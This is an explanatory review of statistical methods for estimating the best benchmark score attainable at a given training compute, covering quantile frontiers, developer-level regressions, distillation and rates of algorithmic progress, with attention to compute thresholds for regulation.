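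Analysts can therefore pick a quantile level such as 0.98 by convention, or estimate the level that matches the frontier. *Quantile estimation of stochastic frontiers with the normal-exponential specification* (Jradi, Parmeter and Ruggiero, 2021) develops the second approach for exponentially distributed inefficiency. Estimating the level requires assumptions about distributions, which quantile regression had avoided. *Quantile Methods for Stochastic Frontier Analysis* (Papadopoulos and Parmeter, 2022) aims to merge quantile regression with stochastic frontier analysis and lists many open questions.

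### A study of several thousand open models

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated how high models score after post-training, given the compute used to train their base models. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and ran roughly 2,000 more. Their main results are based on the leaderboard's second version, which has six benchmarks.

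The compute figures include only the base model's pre-training, so gains from reasoning training or from a teacher model raise the curve without increasing the compute counted.

For each benchmark they fitted a 0.98 quantile curve of the form

q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz),

where z is log compute and σ is the S-shaped function from item response theory. The curve starts near y₀, rises with compute because β can't be negative, and levels off at y₀ + L, which can't exceed 1. They smoothed the sharp corner in the pinball loss to make it easier to minimise. The smoothing slightly raises the curve, as if each score had extra noise with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. If scores at a given compute already vary by 10 points, that adds a little over one point to the estimated 98th percentile.

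The table gives the curves' values at 10^24 FLOP, from a fit to all periods together.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 0.83 |
| BBH | Varied hard reasoning tasks | 0.70 |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 0.56 |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest competition mathematics in the MATH set | 0.54 |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 0.54 |
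| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.42 |

To test whether the curves hold for later models, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. They fitted each curve to one period and tested it on the next, which gave three tests per benchmark. Each test covered only the range of compute that the two periods shared, so the results show how well a curve predicts newer models within that range but provide no evidence about extrapolation to larger models.

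On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of new models scoring below the old curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The best mathematics score attainable at a given compute was rising within months, so too many new models exceeded the curve on MATH Level 5, especially in the earliest test. Too many also exceeded it on IFEval, though to a lesser extent.

The MATH figure of 0.54 is therefore probably out of date. In a separate analysis by model size and date, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the 98th-percentile MATH score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 0.03 at the start of their data to 0.94 at the end. Training a model of that size on 18 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba used for Qwen-2.5, would take 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. This is close enough to 10^24 to suggest that the pooled curve is far below what developers can now achieve. On MMLU-Pro, the 13-billion-parameter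 figure rose only to 0.52, and larger models kept a clear advantage.

Post-training accounts for some of this difference between benchmarks. Base models were close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but well below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Larger base models also often scored lower than smaller ones, while the best post-trained scores rose more steadily. A regulator who tests a base model can therefore badly underestimate what its users will eventually get from it, by an amount that varies between fields.

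### What the coverage tests show

Zhang and colleagues compared the sigmoid with three other shapes: a constant that ignores compute, a separate constant for each range of compute, and an I-spline, a more flexible rising curve. The table shows the average performance of all four in the period after the one used to fit them. Calibration error is the absolute difference between 98% and the share of models under the curve.

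| Shape | Pinball loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.00623 | 3.6% |
| Constant for each range | 0.00500 | 2.8% |
| I-spline | 0.00492 | 2.4% |
| Sigmoid | 0.00493 | 2.2% |

An error of 2.2% is larger than that of a line drawn at a perfect score, which would cover 100% of models and miss the 98% target by only 2.0%. In a range with 20 models, even the true 98th percentile would be off by at least 2 points, because coverage can only be 100%, 95% and so on. Errors below the target matter more, because if coverage is 96%, then 4% of new models exceed the curve, twice as many as intended.

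Good coverage also does not show that compute helps predict scores. If scores had nothing to do with compute, a flat line at the 98th percentile of scores would have perfect coverage at every level of compute.

The pinball loss is better evidence because it penalises a curve for being needlessly high. If the average score were 40%, a line at 100% would have a loss of about 0.012, more than twice the sigmoid's. The sigmoid's loss is 21% below the constant's, so compute helped predict the upper edge among these models. The I-spline did as well as the sigmoid, so the choice of rising curve hardly mattered.

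Elsewhere in the study, compute had little or no visible effect. On the leaderboard's older version, every benchmark was saturated by the third of four periods, and more compute still brought a clear gain only on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues suspect the tests were too old or badly contaminated. They also fitted curves to Epoch AI's evaluations, which include many proprietary models. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock mathematics competition did not.

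In a principal component analysis of the six current benchmarks, the first three components accounted for about 95% of the variation, and only the first rose clearly with compute. If a dangerous skill depends mainly on one of the others, a compute threshold would be a poor way to identify models that have it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the curves on Proteus-2k, a data set of evaluations of models missing from the leaderboard. They describe it as covering 2,400 open-weight models released between April 2024 and March 2026, although their breakdown by base model adds up to 1,346. They chose the most-liked models on Hugging Face that worked with their testing software, and added recent releases from well-known laboratories. The curves fitted to the leaderboard remained above the best new scores on most tasks. The main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5, where the frontier rose mostly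 among models with the most compute.

This shows that the old curves were not too low for the new models, but not that they were accurate. If the curves were exactly at the 98th percentile, about 48 of the 2,400 models should have exceeded them on each benchmark. Popular models are also mostly small. None of the 17 base models named in the breakdown has more than 34 billion parameters, and these 17 account for over 90% of the models counted there.

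Evaluating thousands of models is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues designed a way to choose which ones to test from their compute and size. The method assumes that the cost of testing a model is proportional to its number of parameters. At each step it adds the model that most reduces the sigmoid's average uncertainty per unit of testing cost, with a bonus for levels of compute that have few models so far. About 20% of the full budget produced nearly the same curves as testing every model, and 5% was enough for GPQA and MuSR.

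A regulator could use this method to update a curve with fewer evaluations, but only if the sigmoid is the right shape. In that case, a few well-placed models are enough to estimate its four parameters. The method would be much less useful for finding one exceptional model, because it selects models without using their scores.

### The population behind the percentile

The 98th percentile score depends on which models are counted, so it can change even when the best methods stay the same. Suppose 1,000 models have been trained with similar compute, and 20 of them exceed the 98th percentile. Then hobbyists release another 1,000 versions, all of them weak. The new 98th percentile has 40 models above it, all from the original group, so it equals the old 96th percentile. If the original scores followed a bell curve with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, the frontier would fall from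 60.5 to 57.5. If the frontier rises 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a compute threshold based on it would rise by a factor of about 1.8.

This is a realistic concern for the leaderboard. In the first three months of 2025, the base models that the study lists as having at least ten versions account for about 1,100 models, including 197 versions of Llama 3 8B and 185 of Qwen2.5 14B. At Llama 3 8B's compute, the 98th percentile therefore mostly describes what people achieved by adapting that model. A developer starting from scratch with the same compute and better data might do much better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the true boundary could be higher if their data contain too few models from a family or method that consistently does well.

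There are too few models at the top of the range to estimate a meaningful 98th percentile. The only base model above 14 billion parameters in the same list is Llama 2 70B, which has ten versions. The largest model in earlier periods had 72 billion parameters, and a model of that size would need about 23 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. The curves are therefore of little use for assessing the EU's threshold, where usable data is scarcest.

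The estimate also tends to be too low where a range holds only a few models. On average, the best of 20 models is at about the 95th percentile of the underlying population, and the best of ten is at about the 91st. If small models are plentiful and large ones scarce, estimating the 98th percentile separately in each range will give nearly the right percentile for small models but a lower one for large models, so the frontier will look flatter than it is. Assuming a sigmoid helps because every model contributes to the whole curve, but the height at which the curve levels off still depends heavily on the few largest models.

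Analysts can reduce these problems by keeping a fixed number of versions per base model or by giving every base model the same total weight. The choice changes what the percentile means. With equal weights, it reflects differences between base models more than the skill of the people who adapt them, and the number of independent cases falls sharply. A regulator who publishes a 0.98 frontier should therefore also publish the rule for including and weighting models, and apply the same rule at each update.

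### The rare best model

A small model on the leaderboard shows why Zhang and colleagues preferred a quantile to the maximum. Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, adapted from a Llama model with about a billion parameters, scored 0.83 on BBH and 0.48 on MATH Level 5. The next-best versions of the same base model scored 0.36 and 0.08. A DEA frontier would have to include Benchmaxx, and would imply that a tiny amount of compute is enough to score 0.48 on MATH Level 5.

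Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause. They point out that other developers usually reproduce a real improvement, while an isolated jump may come from training on the test questions or tuning a model to one benchmark. The model's name suggests that it was built to score well on benchmarks.

The 0.98 level alone would not have removed this outlier. The study lists 22 versions of the base model in late 2024 and 25 in early 2025, so the 98th percentile of either group would be its maximum. The sigmoid can pass below the outlier because it is also fitted to hundreds of other models with similar compute. A regulator who estimated a separate 98th percentile for each base model would lose that protection against outliers.

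Zhang and colleagues also checked the scores of leading models for contamination by comparing results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with results on MATH-500, an older test. Models released after the competition did somewhat better on it than their MATH-500 scores predicted, but among 90 models the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.15). Every model in the comparison was newer than MATH-500, so the check could not detect contamination in that test.

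Their other arguments against the maximum are statistical. Like a DEA frontier fitted to noisy scores, the maximum tends to rise with the number of models, so a curve through the maximums partly reflects how many attempts were made at each level of compute. The maximum also can't be checked with anything like a coverage test, because it doesn't predict what share of future models will exceed it. And they argue that people planning a training run want to know what a competitive developer can reliably achieve, without the luck of the single best run.

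That last argument fits the 98th percentile less well than it seems. By definition, a developer picked at random from the population has only a 2% chance of exceeding it. Calling that score reliably achievable assumes that a competitive developer is already among the best few per cent, and that those developers got there by skill rather than luck. This may be reasonable for a database full of amateur fine-tunes, but the coverage tests don't check it.

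Zhang and colleagues describe their curves as a conservative guide to the score attainable with a given amount of compute. For a company planning a budget, underestimating that score is safer than overestimating it, because at worst the company will spend more than it needed to. For a regulator, underestimating is more dangerous, because it could leave dangerous models below the threshold.

The regulator also has to account for how many models are trained. If 100 developers independently train models with the same compute, the chance that at least one exceeds the 98th percentile is 87%. The percentile doesn't measure how far above it that model might be. Suppose true capability at a given compute follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The 98th percentile is then 20.5 points above the average, but the best of 1,000 models will be about 32 points above it. If capability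 rises 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute, a threshold meant to catch that model would have to be about a tenth of one based on the percentile.

A higher quantile brings the curve closer to the best model but needs far more data. In any group of fewer than 1,000 models, the 99.9th percentile is just the highest score in the group. Another option is to estimate how far the true maximum lies above the best recorded score. Cazals and colleagues cite a result that, without noise, this gap follows a Weibull distribution in large samples. However, *Frontier estimation and extreme value theory* warns that estimates of that distribution's parameters are very inaccurate.

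For setting a threshold, the 0.98 curve is more useful for choosing which models to investigate than as an upper limit. Among 1,000 models, about 20 would score above it, few enough for a regulator to retest each one on new questions. Waiting to see whether other developers reproduce a high score, as Zhang and colleagues' reasoning would suggest, works for research but may take too long if the first such model is already dangerous. If the billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.48 on fresh mathematics problems, the regulator would have to take that result into account, even though it is an exception to the 0.98 curve.

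## Dividing the gap between scale, developer and model

A model can score below others trained with equal compute because it is older or because its developer knows less than rivals do. The developer may also have made a poor choice on that one model or had a goal other than a high score, or the recorded compute may be wrong. Frontier methods measure a single gap that combines the effects of most of these causes. Mertens and colleagues tried to separate them by attributing differences in score between 809 language models to compute, release date, developer and a remainder specific to each model.

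### A regression with dates and developers

Their regression is

Y = β₀ + β_c log₁₀(c) + δ_t + ν_j + ε,

where Y is the logit of a model's MMLU-Pro score after a correction for guessing, and c is its training compute. The period effect δ_t is the gain shared by all models released at about the same time. The developer effect ν_j is the average advantage of one developer's models, and ε is whatever remains. The models came out between October 2022 and March 2025, which the study divides into three periods, with the first as the baseline. Ten major developers each have their own effect. The other developers form three groups by the average compute of their models, and the group with the least compute is the baseline. Meta's effect of 0.535, for example, means that its models score 0.535 logits higher than small developers' models with the same compute and period.

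This is an ordinary regression, so it estimates an average rather than a frontier. A model with a remainder of zero is typical for its developer, compute and date, and may still be far from the best attainable score.

Compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores across the 809 models, and developer and period together account for about a fifth. The remaining 47% is variation between individual models that these factors don't explain. The study averages these percentages over every order in which the factors could enter the regression, so that entering first doesn't inflate any factor's share.

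### From effects to compute factors

Effects in logits are hard to picture, so Mertens and colleagues convert them into compute factors. Suppose that a period effect δ raises a model's score. The compute factor M is the multiple of compute that would have raised it by the same amount without the effect:

β_c log₁₀(Mc) = β_c log₁₀(c) + δ.

The logarithm of Mc is the logarithm of M plus the logarithm of c, so the terms in c cancel. That leaves β_c log₁₀(M) = δ, or

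M = 10^(δ/β_c).

Dividing the last period's effect, 0.692, by the slope β_c, 0.789, gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is 7.5. A developer in the first period would therefore have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a typical model from the last period. The same calculation for the middle period, whose effect is 0.702, gives 7.8, so by these estimates all the shared progress came between the first two periods. The standard errors of 0.18 and 0.13 are large enough that some of it may have come later.

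The same formula gives a factor of 2.3 for DeepSeek relative to small developers, and about 61 each for Microsoft and Nvidia. Among models from the ten major developers, those at the 90th percentile of the remainder are 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, that ratio is 186, and the factor for shared progress is 11.

Because the slope is in the exponent, small errors in it change the compute factors a lot. Its standard error is 0.192, so a 95% range runs from about 0.41 to 1.17. Even if the period effect of 0.692 were exactly right, the factor for shared progress could be anything from 4 to 47. The slope is also lower among large models. An advantage of one logit is equivalent to 8 times as much compute at the slope for the smaller half of the major developers' models (1.096), and 138 times as much at the slope for the larger half (0.467).

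The formula also assumes that a better method multiplies effective compute by the same amount at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that gains depend on scale and have helped developers with more compute the most. Mertens and colleagues tested for this by letting the slope change over time. The slope rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, which would make the gain from newer methods about 5.6 times larger at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^22. But the increase is smaller than its standard error, so their data are also consistent with a multiplier that is the same at every scale.

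### How much of the top scores comes from compute

The study's best-known finding, that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the top, comes from comparing the highest-scoring models of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Compute's share rises from 77% for Llama 2 70B to 88% for GPT-4.5.

These shares depend on the compute level chosen as the starting point, because a logarithmic scale has no natural zero. Starting from about 10^18 FLOP reproduces the published figures, while starting from 10^21 FLOP would give 62% and 84%.

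The change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 doesn't depend on a starting point. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 logits. In the regression, compute adds 2.9 logits, shared progress adds 0.7 and the change of developer adds 0.3, while the difference between the individual models subtracts 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute than Llama 2 70B. On this estimate, compute alone could account for the whole improvement.

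But the figure for GPT-4.5's compute is probably much too high. Epoch AI's hardware assumptions imply a range of 9 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP. At the same slope, that range would reduce compute's contribution to between 1.6 and 2.3 logits, which is still most of the rise.

In the rerun without LifeArchitect.AI's compute estimates, DeepSeek-V3 scores highest, at 73.2%. Mertens and colleagues put its training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP and attribute 1.5 logits of its improvement over Llama 2 70B to compute. Epoch AI's estimate is 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 18 times lower. The parameter formula yields the higher figure if N includes all of the model's 671 billion parameters, although only 37 billion are active for each token.

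With Epoch AI's figure and the same slope, compute contributes only 0.5 of the 1.8-logit rise. This calculation is rough, because correcting the compute of every such model would also change the slope. It still suggests that DeepSeek-V3's lead over Llama 2 70B came mostly from better methods and data, so the rerun only weakly supports the claim that scale dominates at the top.

### The 41-fold range within developers

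At the main slope, a factor of 41 corresponds to 1.27 logits, so two models from one developer, released in the same period with the same compute, could score 35% and 65%. Some of that difference must be real, since developers experiment, specialise models and fine-tune them in different ways. Developers also improve within a period, and a fixed developer effect can't capture that improvement, so it ends up in the remainder.

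The rest of the gap is noise in the scores and the compute estimates. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so luck in the choice of questions moves a score by only about half a point. Errors in compute matter much more. If the remainders and the compute errors both follow bell curves, and the errors are typical of records that Epoch AI labels "confident", removing them would narrow the range from 41-fold to about 27-fold. If the errors are instead typical of "likely" records, removing them would narrow it to 2.6-fold. The 27-fold range is more plausible for open models, whose developers usually publish parameter and token counts.

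The remainder therefore can't be treated as a measure of a model's inefficiency. It is also positive for many models, and inefficiency can only lower a score. Jondrow and colleagues' formula could separate inefficiency from noise in the remainder, but an analyst would first have to fit a stochastic frontier and estimate how much of the spread comes from its one-sided inefficiency term.

### Measuring developers from the best one

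The panel method of Schmidt and Sickles turns effects like these into inefficiencies by subtracting each from the highest, which is Nvidia's in the main regression.

| Developer | Effect (logits) | Standard error | Compute needed to match Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 1.0 times |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 1.0 times |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 2.7 times |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 4.6 times |
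| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 5.9 times |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 7.1 times |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 8.8 times |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 9.9 times |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 13 times |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 27 times |

For DeepSeek, the gap is 1.412 − 0.282, or 1.13 logits. Dividing by 0.789 gives 1.43, which corresponds to a factor of 10^1.43, or 27, in compute. This does not imply that DeepSeek wastes 26 of every 27 operations.

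The highest estimate is probably partly due to luck, and Horrace and Schmidt point out in *Confidence Statements for Efficiency Estimates from Stochastic Frontier Models* that using it as the benchmark generally overstates everyone else's inefficiency. The effect can be large here. If ten equally efficient developers had four models each, with remainders as widely spread as those in the study, the best developer would on average look about nine times as efficient as the worst by chance alone.

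Horrace and Schmidt got very different results from two of the three data sets they analysed. In data on 171 Indonesian rice farms over six growing seasons, noise was large compared with the differences between farms. The usual calculation rated the best farm 100% efficient, but the 95% interval for its efficiency ran from 56% to 100%, and they couldn't show that any farm was inefficient even at 75% confidence. Noise was small in the data on ten Texas electric utilities over 18 years, and they identified the best utility with 99.9% confidence. The language model data look more like the farm data, since the remainder accounts for 47% of the variation and developers for only 14–18%.

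The standard errors understate this uncertainty. OpenAI's standard error is already so large that its compute factor relative to small developers has a 95% range of 0.2 to about 550. Nvidia's and Microsoft's are too small because the study clusters its errors by developer. When a developer has its own effect in the regression, its residuals sum to zero, so the clustering formula leaves out the chance variation in how its own models perform.

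Errors in the compute figures also affect the comparison. If the figures for all of DeepSeek's models were 18 times too high, and nothing else changed, the gap with Nvidia would shrink from a factor of 27 to about 1.5. Any DeepSeek models that use all their parameters for each token would need no correction, so the true gap is probably between the two.

The ranking isn't stable across model sizes either. In a regression on only the larger half of the major developers' models, Nvidia comes last. DeepSeek is 2.4 logits ahead of it, which the formula converts into a compute factor of about 160,000. That factor is not credible, because the slope is flat and the regression probably includes very few large Nvidia models. Such an implausible result is a good reason to distrust the figure of 27 as well.

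Even a precisely estimated developer effect can include things other than inefficiency. Schmidt and Sickles warn that it absorbs everything that stays constant for a firm, such as its capital stock. For an AI company, this could be a permanent focus on a language other than English or access to a strong model from which to train smaller ones.

### When a shortfall is a choice

Companies often give up some capability to make a model cheaper to run. They pay to train a model once but pay to run it every time someone uses it, and the cost per token rises with the number of parameters. In 2022, research on Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model suggested that about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the best result for a given training compute. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 554 tokens per parameter, using 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute could have trained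 a model with about 170 billion parameters, which would cost five times as much to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of data to active parameters grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022, and that by August 2025 recent models had reached 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is the right decision. It sets separate compute budgets for training and answering, and lets a developer use the answering budget for several attempts at each question. A budget of 140 billion operations per token is enough for one attempt by a model with 70 billion parameters, or ten by a model with 7 billion. If the smaller model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

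They fitted their formulas to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters, tested on eight simple tasks. The best choice was a much smaller model, trained for much longer, than under the Chinchilla rule. They then trained some models this way, and these outperformed Chinchilla-style models with the same budgets, both before and after fine-tuning. Applying this result to models thousands of times larger is an extrapolation.

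Such a model will look inefficient on a frontier based on single attempts, although its developer may have spent the total budget well. The gap would also mislead a regulator about what users can achieve, because someone who can check answers automatically, for instance by running the code a model writes, needs only one good attempt out of ten.

In Mertens and colleagues' data, developers that focus on small models seem, if anything, to be more compute-efficient, although the relationship is not statistically significant. Other advantages may offset any efficiency these developers lose by training small models for a long time.

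Specialised models fall short for a different reason. BigCode's StarCoder was trained with 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly all of it on computer code, and Meta's NLLB with 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP on translation between some 200 languages. Both would look inefficient on a test of general knowledge in English. Bilingual models may lose less. GLM-130B, from China's Tsinghua University, was trained on equal amounts of Chinese and English. If the Chinese half had added nothing to its English score, the loss would be roughly equivalent to halving its compute, or 0.24 logits, which would lower a score of 50% to 44%.

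A developer may also use compute to train a model to refuse dangerous requests or admit uncertainty. MMLU-Pro gives no credit for either, so the model falls short of the best score attainable with its total training compute. A regulator probably wouldn't consider that compute wasted, but shouldn't assume the lower score is permanent, because someone with access to the model's parameters may be able to undo the training.

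Separate efficiencies for separate skills would help with some of these cases. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, model scores on 12 benchmarks as the product of a few underlying skills, such as reasoning and following instructions. For model family i and skill k, the level of skill is

θ_ik = α_ik + β_k1 log(s) + β_k2 log(t) + β_k3 log(s) log(t),

where s is the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens. They took this equation from stochastic frontier analysis, but without its one-sided error, so they predict a typical score and not the best attainable. The intercept α_ik is the family's efficiency at turning compute into that skill, and a family can be efficient at one skill and poor at another. Because parameters and tokens enter separately, the model can also allow for a deliberately small model trained on a lot of data, instead of counting its unusual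 mix as a fault. The intercept still absorbs data quality, post-training and anything else peculiar to the family.

### Distillation as borrowed compute

Mertens and colleagues include teacher models in what they call a developer's "secret sauce", along with good data and engineering. But a developer that distils a larger model benefits from the compute that it or someone else used to train that model. The smaller model's high score is real, but it isn't evidence that the developer's own methods are better.

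In the study's first period, the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% was Google's Flan-UL2, trained with 10^23.1 FLOP. Later it was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, with 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction. The study attributes the reduction about equally to shared progress and to developers' own technology. However, Nvidia made Minitron 4B by shrinking a 15-billion-parameter model and training the result to imitate the original. Training the original on 8 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly six times as much as Flan-UL2, so there is no reduction if that compute is counted.

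The compute saved by distillation depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examined versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. Distillation was worth a several-fold increase in pre-training compute on GPQA Diamond and an increase of several orders of magnitude on MATH. About 4 billion tokens can be enough, and training a 32-billion-parameter model on that many takes around 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.02% of the compute used to train Qwen2.5-32B. Smaller distilled models retained less of R1's ability. On GPQA, R1 scored 71.5%, the 32-billion-parameter model 62.1% and the 1.5-billion-parameter model 33.8%.

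Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation gives a several-fold gain in compute efficiency across a broad range of tasks, which is probably too little to make up for a rival's tenfold advantage in compute. Compute factors multiply, so an analyst can divide this gain out. If a developer appears 20 times as efficient as its peers and distillation accounts for a factor of 5, its other advantages account for the remaining factor of 4.

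To compare developers' methods, an analyst should remove the compute borrowed from teacher models, or compare only models trained without teachers. A regulator who wants to know what someone could build below a compute threshold should leave it in if that person has access to a suitable teacher. Anyone can download an open model and train on its outputs, but this is much harder when a company keeps its best model private or sells access only to selected customers.

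## How fast the frontier moves

Mertens and colleagues removed the effect of release date to compare developers. A regulator needs to know that effect, because a frontier estimated from last year's models may already be too low. Researchers usually express the effect as the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given score. A rate of 3 times a year means the same score takes a third as much compute as a year earlier. Published estimates for language models range from about 2 to 60 times a year.

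### Frontier shift and catch-up

A developer's results can improve from one year to the next because somebody has found better methods, which moves the frontier (frontier shift). They can also improve because the developer has adopted methods that its rivals already used, which moves the developer closer to the frontier (catch-up). Economists separate the two effects with the Malmquist index.

Write F₀(y) for the compute at which the first year's frontier reaches a score of y, and F₁(y) for the same in the second year. If a developer uses compute C₀ to score y₀ in the first year and C₁ to score y₁ in the second, then

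catch-up = [C₀/F₀(y₀)] ÷ [C₁/F₁(y₁)]

frontier shift = √( F₀(y₀)/F₁(y₀) × F₀(y₁)/F₁(y₁) ).

The index is the product of catch-up and frontier shift. Catch-up compares the developer's compute factors in the two years. Frontier shift is how much the compute required at the frontier fell, averaged over the developer's old and new scores because the fall may differ between them.

On the invented frontier 40 + 12(z − 24), where z is again log compute, model C scored 28 and had a compute factor of 10. Suppose that a year later the frontier is 6 points higher everywhere, and C's developer scores 52 with 10^25 FLOP. The new frontier reaches 52 at 10^24.5 FLOP, so the developer's compute factor is now 3.2, and catch-up is 10/3.2, or 3.2. Six points correspond to half an order of magnitude of compute, so frontier shift is also 3.2, and multiplying the two gives a tenfold improvement.

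Frontier shift lets somebody reach a dangerous score with less compute, while catch-up increases the number of developers who can do so. Some writers on AI use "catch-up" to mean the fall in the compute needed to match a score that a leading model has already reached. Economists would call most of that fall frontier shift.

Economists usually calculate the index with DEA, but DEA causes problems when applied to AI models. If the new score is higher than any from the first year, DEA gives no value for F₀(y₁), so the index is undefined for developers who set records. A frontier drawn from one year's models can also appear to move backwards if the best developers didn't train a model of a particular size that year. Pooling all models released so far prevents this, and is reasonable because old methods remain available, but one contaminated score can then distort the frontier for years. The published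 rates for language models come from simpler calculations.

### Tracing the cheapest model

One approach is to fix a score and track the least training compute that has reached it. The analyst lists the models that reached the score in order of release, keeps each one that used less compute than all earlier ones, and fits a line to the log of their compute against time. If the lowest compute was 10^24 FLOP in January 2024 and 4 × 10^22 FLOP in January 2026, the compute needed fell by a factor of 25 in two years, or a factor of 5 per year.

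This requires no formula relating compute to capability, but each line depends on a handful of models. Anson Ho, who surveyed the estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026, gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million times, over a year. A more likely explanation is that Grok 4 used more compute than it needed to. Because the first model to reach a score may have used more compute than necessary, the measured fall in compute after it includes any inefficiency on its developer's part as well as frontier shift. Keeping only the models that used the least compute also favours those whose compute is understated, as DEA does.

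In 2025, Aaron Scher applied this method at several levels of capability to models released between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI lists Scher's median estimate as 16 times a year, although one capability level gave 30,000. The weighted average across levels is about 60, or about 25 without that level. Scher's overall guess is 20, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

Comparing a new model with a much older one makes the estimate less sensitive to exact timing. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scored much higher on MMLU. Based on how compute affected other GPT models' scores, an estimate cited in Ho's survey finds this gain equivalent to multiplying training compute by 2 to 5 each year.

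### Fitting compute and time together

The other approach fits a single equation to many models. In its simplest form, capability rises by k with each tenfold increase in compute and by g with each year of better methods. The compute needed for a fixed capability then falls by a factor of 10^(g/k) a year. Mertens and colleagues use the same conversion for their compute factors.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study that Ho also led, is the usual source for the historical rate. It modeled the loss of language models released from 2012 to 2023 as a function of parameter count, training tokens and release year, assuming that methods improve at a steady exponential rate. It estimated about a threefold improvement a year, for pre-training only. A later calculation on updated data gave a 95% range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

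Ho and colleagues used their capabilities index instead of loss, and estimated the effect of compute separately. Models within each of three Llama families share the same methods, so differences in their capability should mostly reflect compute. On average, a tenfold increase in compute raised the index by 0.39. Among leading models that were not distilled, the part of the index that compute didn't explain rose by about 0.30 a year. That yearly gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.30/0.39), or about 6.

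The estimate depends heavily on which Llama family provides the slope. Llama 2's slope is 0.46 per tenfold increase in compute, which gives a factor of 4 a year. Llama 3.1's is 0.28, which gives a factor of 20. A flatter slope means that better methods account for more of the improvement, and that each point of that improvement is equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues didn't know why Llama 3.1's slope was so low, and trusted that estimate least.

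*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon of frontier models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, increasing about 3.3-fold each year.

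Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the horizon grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.454. To raise the horizon 3.3-fold a year through compute alone, a developer would need about 14 times as much compute each year (3.3^(1/0.454)). Actual training compute grew about 4-fold a year, so better methods would have to account for the remaining factor of about 3.4. Whitfill and colleagues' own data give 3.5 for this factor. If the power were 0.35, the factor would be more than 7.

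### How much of the spread comes from method

The table collects the main estimates. The two additional results from Ho and colleagues' data are as listed in Epoch AI's survey.

| Estimate | Data | Method | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss, 2012–2023, pre-training only | Joint equation | 3 times | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons, 2019–2025 | Joint equation, slope from two families | 3.5 times | 2–37 |
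| Ho and colleagues | Capabilities index to 2025, most capable models | Joint equation, slope from Llama families | 6 times | 1–50 |
| The same | The same index, models with the best methods | The same | 9 times | 3–40 |
| The same | The same index | Ordinary regression | 20 times | 7–40 |
| The same | The same index | Cheapest model | 10 times | 2–400 |
| Scher | A composite index, 2023–2025 | Cheapest model | 16 times | 2–200 |
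| Anson Ho, for Epoch AI | All training compute, early 2026 | Judgement | 10 times | 2–50 |

Four of these figures come from one team and one capabilities index, yet they run from 6 to 20. Choices of method alone can therefore produce a threefold difference. All the ranges include every rate between 7 and 37.

Part of the remaining difference comes from what the studies cover. The lowest figure excludes post-training, and reasoning training alone cut the pre-training compute needed for some scores about tenfold. Spread over two years, a tenfold gain multiplies the annual rate by 3.2, enough to raise a rate of 3 to nearly 10. But that gain happened once, so a rate that includes it may be too high for years without a comparable advance.

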